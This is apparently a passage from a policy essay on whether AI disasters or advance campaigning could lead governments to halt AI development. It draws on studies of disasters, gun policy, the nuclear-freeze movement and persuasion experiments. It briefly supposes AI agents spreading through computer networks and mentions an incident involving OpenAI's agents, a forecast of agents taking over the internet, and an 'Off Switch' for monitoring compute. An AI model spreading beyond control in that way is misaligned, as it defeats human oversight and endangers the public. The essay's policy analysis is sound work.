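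An AI disaster could involve a present danger or a future risk. If AI agents were still spreading through computer networks, governments might shut down data centres within hours, whatever people had thought of AI before. Once engineers had contained the agents, there would be strong pressure to switch the data centres back on. Whether to stop the development of better models would be a separate decision, about a future risk. Countries that closed reactors or imposed lockdowns protected themselves even when they acted alone, but a country that halted AI alone might not.

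### How voters respond to many disasters

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of famous cases by studying many events, or many people affected by a single event. Most of these studies are about extreme weather and guns, and none is about halting a technology.

In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Hazlett and Mildenberger used the timing of California wildfires to measure their effect on votes. Support for costly climate-related ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and almost absent in Republican-dominated ones.

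This study is some of the best evidence that a disaster influences people who already accept an explanation for it, because Democrats are much more likely to believe in climate change. But Democratic and Republican areas differ in many other ways, and since the study compares areas, it can't show which individuals changed their votes.

Data on individuals show a different pattern. *Flooding the vote* (Arin, Devereux and colleagues, 2025) examined the German floods of July 2021, two months before a federal election. Exposure to the floods made people who had not voted Green before 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do so, but it made previous Green voters less likely to vote Green again. If a Green vote indicates concern about the climate, the floods moved less concerned people towards supporting climate action. That counts against the idea that prior concern is necessary, at least for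 a change in votes. The loss of earlier supporters is harder to interpret, because previous Green voters could only stay or leave.

Other studies of the same floods found smaller effects. Garside and Zhai (2022), in *If not now, when?*, estimated that people in flooded areas were 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote Green. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, which used a survey of more than 600,000 Germans, found that exposure alone was unlikely to overcome political inertia on climate change. Arin and colleagues argue that area-level studies understate the effect, partly because they count people who moved away from the flood zones as unaffected, even though those people reacted more strongly.

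Comparing people near a disaster with people farther away also misses any reaction the whole country shares. ECFR's *Flash in the pan* reports that support for the German Greens reached 28% after Fukushima, although the accident happened in Japan. An AI disaster might alarm people everywhere at once, and studies of this kind would predict that poorly.

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Alfano, Cagnoli and colleagues, 2025) covers 71,922 people in 68 countries. Exposure to most types of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but attributing extreme weather to climate change did. Blaming climate change may increase support for climate policies, or people who already support the policies may be more likely to blame climate change.

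Some evidence also suggests that people tire of disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and finds that public attention fell significantly in the two later periods. Six storms per period is a small sample, and storms differ in severity. Even if the decline is real, it began during the pandemic, so it may reflect tiredness with bad news in general and is weak evidence of how people respond to repeated warnings about one danger.

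### How legislators respond

Voters can react to a disaster without changing what legislators do. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the American counties where they happened. A comparison of successful shootings with failed ones gave similar results.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020) that state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a shooting increased the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions by about 75%. Where Democrats were in control, the laws passed showed no significant change. Lawmakers' existing beliefs therefore helped determine which bills passed after the same kind of event.

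A newer study, Chen and Kappelman's *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025), tested whether individual legislators change their positions after a mass shooting. It scored 14,585 state legislators by their votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022, and compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with others who never did. The average effect of the 53 shootings was close to zero. The study ruled out an average effect larger than about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. It also found no detectable effect from school shootings or from shootings with nine or more deaths.

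One example shows how misleading a single case can be. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the local state senator, a Republican, helped pass a strict gun law. His votes had moved a long way towards gun control. But shifts that large were as common among legislators who had no shooting in their district, and most of his shift already appeared in his score for 2012, a year almost over when the shooting happened.

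Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators who had experienced a shooting in their district. One Republican recalled a warning from the party that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this. Their results concern votes, so they don't show whether a shooting affects which bills reach a vote. Legislators' minds are also especially hard to change on guns, because the parties' positions became fixed long ago. Both American parties were still internally divided over AI in 2026, so an AI disaster might change more minds.

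Poliquin expects preparation to matter more in future. He told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter gun control had become better organised and would be ready with specific policies whenever the subject was in the news.

European parties mostly don't change their message after a disaster. Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties’ Environmental Attention*, analysed more than 260,000 press releases and found that only Green parties paid more attention to the environment after extreme weather. According to LSE, the releases came from 68 parties in nine countries between 2010 and 2020. The parties that responded were therefore the ones that already cared, although press releases are weak evidence of how a party would vote.

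### When severe disasters lead to less policy

Worse disasters don't reliably lead to better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries using their governments' ratings of their own progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. Sixty-three countries reported an improvement between 2007–11 and 2011–15. But countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters reported no more progress than the others, and if anything slightly less. Self-ratings could hide a real effect, because a government may judge itself more harshly after a disaster exposes its weaknesses.

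Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, suggest why a disaster might increase concern but reduce action. In their model, a climate disaster has two effects on a government seeking re-election. Voters give too much weight to recent events, so they expect more disasters and usually want more done to prevent them. The disaster also destroys output and creates rebuilding work, which makes money and officials' time scarcer. Spending on prevention falls if this scarcity has a larger effect than the change in what voters want.

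Up to a point, severity makes little difference to this balance, because doubling the damage roughly doubles both the strain on resources and the value of extra prevention. When damage is very severe, the strain grows faster than the damage, while the value of extra prevention may level off. In the model, the worst disasters can therefore be especially likely to crowd out prevention, though this result depends on the model's assumptions.

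The two effects can also fade at different speeds. In a simplified version of the model, the change in prevention after t years is:

aλ^t − bμ^t

Here a is the amount that greater concern initially adds to prevention, and b is the amount that scarcer resources initially subtract. Each year, a share λ of the first effect and a share μ of the second remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 3, b is 1, λ is 0.6 and μ is 0.9. Prevention rises by 2 immediately after the disaster. Three years later, concern adds only 0.65 while scarcity still subtracts 0.73, so the government does less prevention than it would have done without the disaster.

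The paper illustrates this with eight major storms that hit Western Europe within five weeks in 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more weather disasters that year than usual. Galanis and colleagues compared these four with 12 other countries, none of which had passed laws to limit climate change in the 1980s. From 1990 to 2000, the four had on average 0.3 fewer such laws, and they passed none until 1997. Yet concern about global warming had tended to rise most where the damage was greatest, with a rise of 30 percentage points in Luxembourg.

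The researchers present this as an illustration and not a test, which is sensible given only 16 countries. The result disappears under a looser definition of an extreme year, and the link between damage and concern depends on including Luxembourg. Finland counted as badly hit because it had two disasters in a year and normally had almost none. The same storms struck Britain, Germany and France, but these were comparison countries because they had more disasters in a typical year.

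A halt to AI would need less public money than rebuilding after a storm. But an AI disaster that damaged the economy could make a government less willing to give up the growth it expected from AI. Officials might also concentrate on repairs and defences. Galanis and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 local responses to extreme weather, in which communities mostly tried to manage the risk and rarely proposed measures to limit climate change. The equivalent for AI would be better cybersecurity while companies kept building more capable models.

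### Weaknesses of the evidence

People remember thalidomide and the ozone hole largely because governments acted on them. Scares that governments didn't act on attract fewer historians, so nobody knows how often prior concern led to no action. Even if nine out of ten famous halts followed years of worry, that would be little evidence that worry makes a halt more likely if the same was true of forgotten scares. The studies of shootings and weather avoid much of this problem by including every event that meets a definition, but they measure much smaller political changes than a halt.

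Before thalidomide and September 11, detailed policy proposals existed but the public was paying little attention to the danger, so these cases help separate the effects of ready policy from those of concern. Both disasters led to major laws, but neither led to a lasting halt. After Fukushima, Japan had a worried public but no ready policy, and its halt to nuclear power did not last. These cases suggest that concern and ready policy have different effects and that neither can replace the other, but there are too few cases to be confident.

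Counting the cases in the table can't settle the question. The table has only 19 rows, and its five conditions could combine in 32 ways even if each were a simple yes or no. Several rows also cover the same event, with four on Fukushima and two each on Three Mile Island and COVID-19. Hindsight may also have influenced the ratings.

Intense rivalry may be the condition that matters most for AI, but it has the least evidence. Only four cases involve it, and three of those come from the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. The fourth is the break-in of July 2026, whose political consequences are still unfolding. None of the four involved a disaster that killed large numbers of people, so there is no direct precedent for how governments in an intense rivalry would respond to one.

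## How concern might be built before a disaster

Fear of nuclear war spread quickly in the United States in the early 1980s, although no accident or attack had set it off. The campaign that grew out of this fear is the closest precedent for raising concern about AI before a disaster, because its supporters also wanted two rivals to stop at the same time. People worried about AI now use many of the same methods, a few of which researchers have tested in experiments.

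### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, urged American peace groups to change their demands. Several wanted the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked the Soviet Union to stop too. In April 1980 she published a proposal for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

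Activists first took the proposal for a nuclear freeze to local votes. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Many of those towns also voted for Ronald Reagan. In 1982, nine of the ten states that held a referendum approved the freeze, and hundreds of thousands of people marched for disarmament in New York. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

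The Reagan administration helped campaigners by raising public concern about nuclear war itself. It was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and a few of its officials spoke as if Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes one official who recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt. AI companies have similarly added to concern about AI by releasing unsettling products while their own staff called the technology dangerous.

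The freeze campaign had some influence in Congress. In December 1982 legislators held up money for the MX, a new missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme. In May 1983 NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the House had backed a freeze by 278 votes to 149. But the resolution was not binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a condition that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow in time. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

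The White House took the campaign seriously. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar describes a memo in which an aide argued that the administration could not "co-opt" much of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze". Maar thinks Reagan took away the campaign's momentum in 1983 by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Officials had already borrowed an idea from protesters in Europe. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to History News Network, a State Department official told an activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. In 1987 the two countries agreed to almost exactly what Reagan had offered.

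Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for that treaty and for the wider reductions that followed. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, thinks both sides of the argument are unbalanced, because historians of Reagan mostly play the movement down and former members wrote most of its history. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, often met Western campaigners and said he had absorbed their ideas, but he also had a failing economy to rescue. The Cold War was over by the time both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons in the early 1990s. The campaign is therefore good evidence that concern can grow without a disaster, but it only weakly supports the idea that concern can stop an arms race while the rivalry lasts. Overpeck cites polls from 1982 in which about 8 in 10 Americans supported a freeze and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would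 honour one.

### A hundred million viewers

On November 20, 1983, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. A network executive had the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*. About 100 million people watched. Freeze groups had obtained advance copies, and they organised viewing parties, wrote discussion guides and trained members to give interviews. Conservatives expected mass hysteria and accused the network of helping the Soviet Union.

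*The Day After* barely changed public opinion. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear weapons or start a new campaign against them. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan, apparently because some viewers rallied round him. Overpeck cites another poll in which support for the nuclear freeze was the same before and after the film.

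One reason may be that the film had few people left to persuade, since nearly three quarters of Americans already supported a freeze. Fear of war was also past its peak. Powell reports in a master's thesis that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war had been falling since 1982.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and found larger effects. They surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it substantially affected how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds. People felt less able to prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

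Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, but other news could have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks three days after the broadcast. People who intend to act also may not do so, and Crossen and colleagues found no sign of mass mobilisation when they looked at contacts with Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups.

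The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger more without changing what they want the government to do. Getting people to think about AI more would help campaigners, since most Americans already worry about it but few treat it as a priority. Viewers' lower sense of personal influence would be less helpful. Overpeck quotes a teenager who said that he and his friends had discussed the film for a few days and then tired of it.

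Overpeck found no immediate change in Reagan's nuclear policy after *The Day After*, the film people often credit with changing it. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and told officials to speed up work on missile defence. He had watched the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in *Diary Entry* (1983) that it "left me greatly depressed". The lesson he drew was that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a war. Gizmodo concludes from his diary that he thought the film supported the policy he already had.

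Reagan became more conciliatory, but the film is only one possible cause. He had been saying since April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. In November 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders. In a diary entry the following week, quoted by the National Security Archive, Reagan called Soviet leaders "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should reassure them. He also discussed a private channel to Moscow with his secretary of state that day. The film probably strengthened his long-standing dislike of nuclear war.

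### Letters, resignations and demonstrations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over 50,000 people signed the letter within two months, but the leading companies did not pause.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories of the letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. One also remarked that many people in the field think governments need a first catastrophe before they can regulate. The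 sample was small and made up of volunteers, but their answers suggest that the fairest way to judge the letter is by the attention it attracted. It attracted a great deal, but ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story, and nobody has separated the two effects.

The letter also shows the danger of false alarms. Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe, so opponents can cite the letter as proof that such warnings are hysterical. That criticism is unfair. The letter called for companies to wait until they were confident that the risks were manageable and did not predict an imminent disaster, but voters rarely remember the exact wording of a warning from three years ago.

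Campaigners could reduce the damage by saying in advance what they expect, when they expect it, and what evidence would count against their forecasts. Dario Amodei came close to this when he forecast when agents might be able to take over the internet. If AI agents still have nothing like that ability in late 2027, it will be fair to criticize his forecast. Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is much harder to check, because a decade without a catastrophe would fit it well.

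Warnings from insiders seem to have had more political effect in 2026 than earlier letters did, and some of those insiders made considerable sacrifices to give them. A researcher who resigns gives up a high salary, which is a reason to believe the fear is sincere. An executive who gives a similar warning before selling shares to the public sacrifices much less. Evidence of sincerity matters because most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies.

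Researchers can also demonstrate dangerous behaviour in controlled tests, which should be more persuasive than a prediction. Sceptics studied by Philip Tetlock's group expected to change their estimates more after such a test than after 100,000 deaths. But demonstrations have often led to arguments about whether the test was realistic. Researchers who already think the danger is extreme may be tempted to overstate an ambiguous result, and sceptics may be tempted to dismiss a clear one. Both sides could agree beforehand what result would be alarming and let an independent evaluator run the test.

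### Experiments on what changes minds

The most relevant experiment concerns a harm much smaller than extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups in June 2024. One group read about political campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example with fake recordings of candidates. Two groups read about ordinary uses, such as organising a campaign or finding likely supporters, and the fourth read nothing.

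They then asked everyone whether governments should immediately stop and forbid the development, training and use of powerful AI systems for the time being. Support was 29% in the group that read nothing and 38% in the group that read about deception. With about 497 people in each group, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is roughly 6 points, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly small.

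Jungherr and colleagues repeated the test with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, varying which party had used the deceptive AI. Support for a ban started at 28% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. It rose significantly among Democrats whichever party was to blame. No group thought significantly worse of the party responsible. People who dislike a use of AI may therefore direct their anger at the technology rather than at the politicians who used it. Jungherr and colleagues worry that this could lead to sweeping bans that block useful applications while parties keep deceiving people.

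The result suggests that people who want a halt can build support for it by describing familiar harms, without mentioning extinction. But participants answered the question right after the reading, and it mentioned neither China nor the downsides of stopping. Support might be lower if the wording reminded people of a rival, as with the polls on nuclear tests.

Direct arguments about extinction seem to work best on people who are new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience asked questions. People estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if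 companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

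Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as everyone else. They differed from the experts only afterward, so the difference came from how new the argument was to them, not from how worried they had been.

The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question that left out the assumption that nobody would interfere. The audience had also chosen to attend, and such a talk may have no effect on people who would never go.

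Personalised messages might reach further. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a system that people use to write personalised scenarios about a distant policy risk, so that the risk feels closer. It did feel closer, including to people with unfavourable views of AI. The effects on attitudes were less consistent. In the first of two studies, they were at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and chance could explain them. In the second, they ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the comparison and on people's prior views of AI. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would move an average person past about a fifth of the population. Companies that oppose a halt could use the same technique to make the benefits of AI or the threat from a rival country feel close.

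All these studies surveyed people soon after the message, so they don't show whether anyone voted differently or called a legislator, or how long the change lasted.

### Present harms and feeding the race

Some critics think campaigners should not try to increase fear of extinction. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of extinction was fearmongering and took attention from the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's complaint about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

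*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants took part. People saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

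This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry. It does not settle what happens inside institutions, where attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and expertise. Likewise, officials who spend time on data centres or fake videos have less time for preventing a loss of control.

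Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that alarm about AI helps the companies it seems to threaten. In an ordinary moral panic, they write, outsiders condemn a group with little power, but the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who build and sell it, and saying a product could end civilisation advertises its power. They also think the word "AI" covers so many technologies that rules about AI in general are bound to fail.

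Their second point is useful to anyone drafting a halt, because they would have to define exactly which systems to stop. The first is harder to apply to researchers who resigned, or to groups that want the companies shut down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the heavy investment in AI, which is that ChatGPT impressed investors and then worried other people.

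Even so, there is evidence that fear of AI has contributed to the race to build it. Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic went into the business partly because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it first. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had done more than anyone to speed up its development by getting so many people interested in it.

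Campaigners can't fully avoid this problem, since explaining why a technology is dangerous usually means explaining how powerful it could be. They can at least attach the warning to a proposal that would also bind rivals, as Forsberg did. Someone who hears that AI is dangerous and that China is building it may conclude that America should hurry. A credible way for both countries to stop gives that person another option.

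### Protest and party politics

Protests against AI have achieved the most where their targets were local. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary stops to data-centre construction in San Francisco, New York State, Thailand and Hamilton, Canada. They also describe activists in Amsterdam throwing acid-filled balloons at a construction site. Such attacks could make it easier for officials to treat peaceful campaigners as a security problem.

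The freeze movement worked hard to look respectable. It put its headquarters in St Louis, away from the coastal cities where peace groups were strongest, and won the support of most major churches. For *The Day After*, one organiser suggested displaying American flags. This approach won over many people who would not normally have joined a protest, but it did not keep the issue out of party politics. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence of this. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the election heavily. Maar adds that politicians used the idea to win votes and then supported weaker versions of it.

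Once people have taken sides, new messages may only confirm what they think. A television programme followed two families who watched *The Day After*. The family that opposed a nuclear freeze considered the film propaganda, and the family that supported one thought it would wake people up.

AI was not yet this partisan in 2026, since Hawley, Moran and other Republicans had sponsored bills to regulate it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to recruit from both parties soon. They may also need to accept supporters with different motives, because a Republican who worries about children and a Democrat who worries about corporate power could vote for the same restriction.

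People may tire of a message repeated for years. News coverage of the freeze fell quickly after 1983, and the movement shrank with it. The studies do not show that the warnings themselves made people indifferent, though, and the campaign had also lost an election while the president had begun to sound like its supporters. A more specific risk is the helplessness that Schofield and Pavelchak measured. A campaign may tire people less if it gives them something to do that could plausibly work, such as voting in a local referendum.

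### Briefings and ready policies

Persuading the public is slow, and a halt might depend more on a few hundred officials. According to *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on LessWrong, congressional staff will meet almost anyone who asks, and many agree in principle that AI is dangerous. But they don't act, because they are waiting for a crisis. If a visitor presses them to support something radical before then, they may decide that the visitor doesn't understand how Congress works and stop taking suggestions, though they stay friendly.

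The essay therefore recommends publishing predictions and drafting workable proposals, then presenting them when a relevant crisis occurs. Its title comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". In 2008, Congress passed a huge rescue programme for banks three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

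Readers raised two good objections. One pointed out that the second Trump administration made many radical changes without waiting for a crisis. The other warned that every interest group has proposals ready, and that some groups are less honest than others. A drafted bill therefore makes a response more likely but does not guarantee a good one. The stalled drug bills of 1933 and 1961 eventually succeeded partly because the officials who would use the new powers had helped write the bills, which suggests involving the agencies early.

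Preparing for a halt requires drafting much more than a bill. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for governments to restrict dangerous AI development together if they ever decide to. They work at MIRI and want an eventual halt, but they argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to stop, just as a factory needs an emergency switch even if its managers expect never to use it. Their list of about 400 research questions includes how much computing power advanced AI will need, how governments could monitor the chips that provide it, and how to learn the right lessons from an emergency.

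This is the most useful kind of preparation if the models of the race are right, because fear leads rivals to stop only when each can check on the other. It also carries a serious risk, because an authority that could switch off AI development everywhere would be very powerful. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of locking in a harmful regime as moderate even in the scenario they prefer. Governments could limit that danger by requiring several countries to approve each use of the switch, though this would also make the switch slower to use.

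### Finding the cause and practising the response

OpenAI admitted what its agents had done in July 2026, but a company facing certain lawsuits after a deadly accident might say much less. Governments can prepare by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and giving investigators a legal right to see them. State laws already require companies to report serious incidents, but those reports give only the company's own account.

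Aviation provides a good model for investigating AI accidents. In the United States, an independent board investigates crashes and a separate agency makes the rules, so the investigators are free to criticise the regulator. By contrast, the international team that investigated the origins of COVID-19 did not reach Wuhan until about a year after the outbreak began, and it depended on the Chinese government for data. Investigators with access to data could also establish that AI had not caused an accident, which would protect the public from false alarms and make a later finding that AI was at fault more believable.

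Emergency exercises let officials find out who would be in charge before a real emergency, though the evidence from pandemics is mixed. In December 2019 South Korean health experts practised for a scenario in which a family brought an unknown pneumonia back from China, and within weeks they were using what they had worked out about testing for a new virus. American officials ran a larger exercise that year, about a flu pandemic, and found that agencies were confused about their roles, but they had fixed little by the time COVID-19 arrived. Officials might use an AI exercise to find out who could order a data centre to shut down and how quickly its operators would comply. The exercise would help only if someone had the authority and money to fix the problems it revealed.

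Rival governments also need contact before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. The AI hotline that Trump and Xi agreed to pursue could help each side judge whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other's research was going. Scientists from both countries could meet to start work on that harder problem. If they had already agreed on how to monitor computing power, they could advise both governments after a disaster. However, a government could use such talks to appear cautious while it kept racing to develop AI.

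Campaign groups also have to be ready to grow. Before *The Day After*, the freeze groups planned telephone lines with local numbers so that worried viewers could reach a nearby organiser, and prepared a manual with background facts and advice for members who had never given an interview. No surge of recruits came, but the planning was sensible, since nobody could have done it in the week after the broadcast. Rapid growth also brings problems. Maar argues that the freeze campaign weakened as it took in more diverse supporters and moved from local organising to lobbying in Washington. A group that expects sudden growth needs to decide beforehand which demands it won't give up.

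### Hoping for a disaster

People who expect governments to act only after a disaster may start to hope for one, reasoning that a thousand deaths would be the lesser evil if they prevented human extinction. This assumes that the disaster would lead to the right response. Rob Bensinger thought a warning shot was more likely to make things a lot worse than a lot better. If he was right, hoping for one would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about the outcome. The people who died would also have had no say in the trade-off.

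A group can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as a fire service does. The two are harder to separate when the group expects to benefit. Such a group might put less effort into preventing small accidents, or exaggerate an ambiguous one. The LessWrong essay recommends that advocates "ruthlessly exploit the good-enough crisis". It adds that when advocates say their policy would have prevented the crisis, it helps if this is true.

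A stricter rule would be to propose only what the event supports. Walter Campbell had wanted a stronger drug law for years, but his call for a drug safety law after the elixir deaths still met this standard, while the argument for invading Iraq after September 11 did not.

A halt to AI would often go further than was needed to prevent a similar disaster. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, better security might prevent another such attack, and the case for a halt would rest on dangers that had not yet appeared. Campaigners could admit this and argue that the attack was evidence about those dangers, without claiming that only a halt could prevent another attack. This argument would be less effective in the first week, when people want a simple remedy. But it would give opponents less to expose later, which matters because a halt would need support for years.
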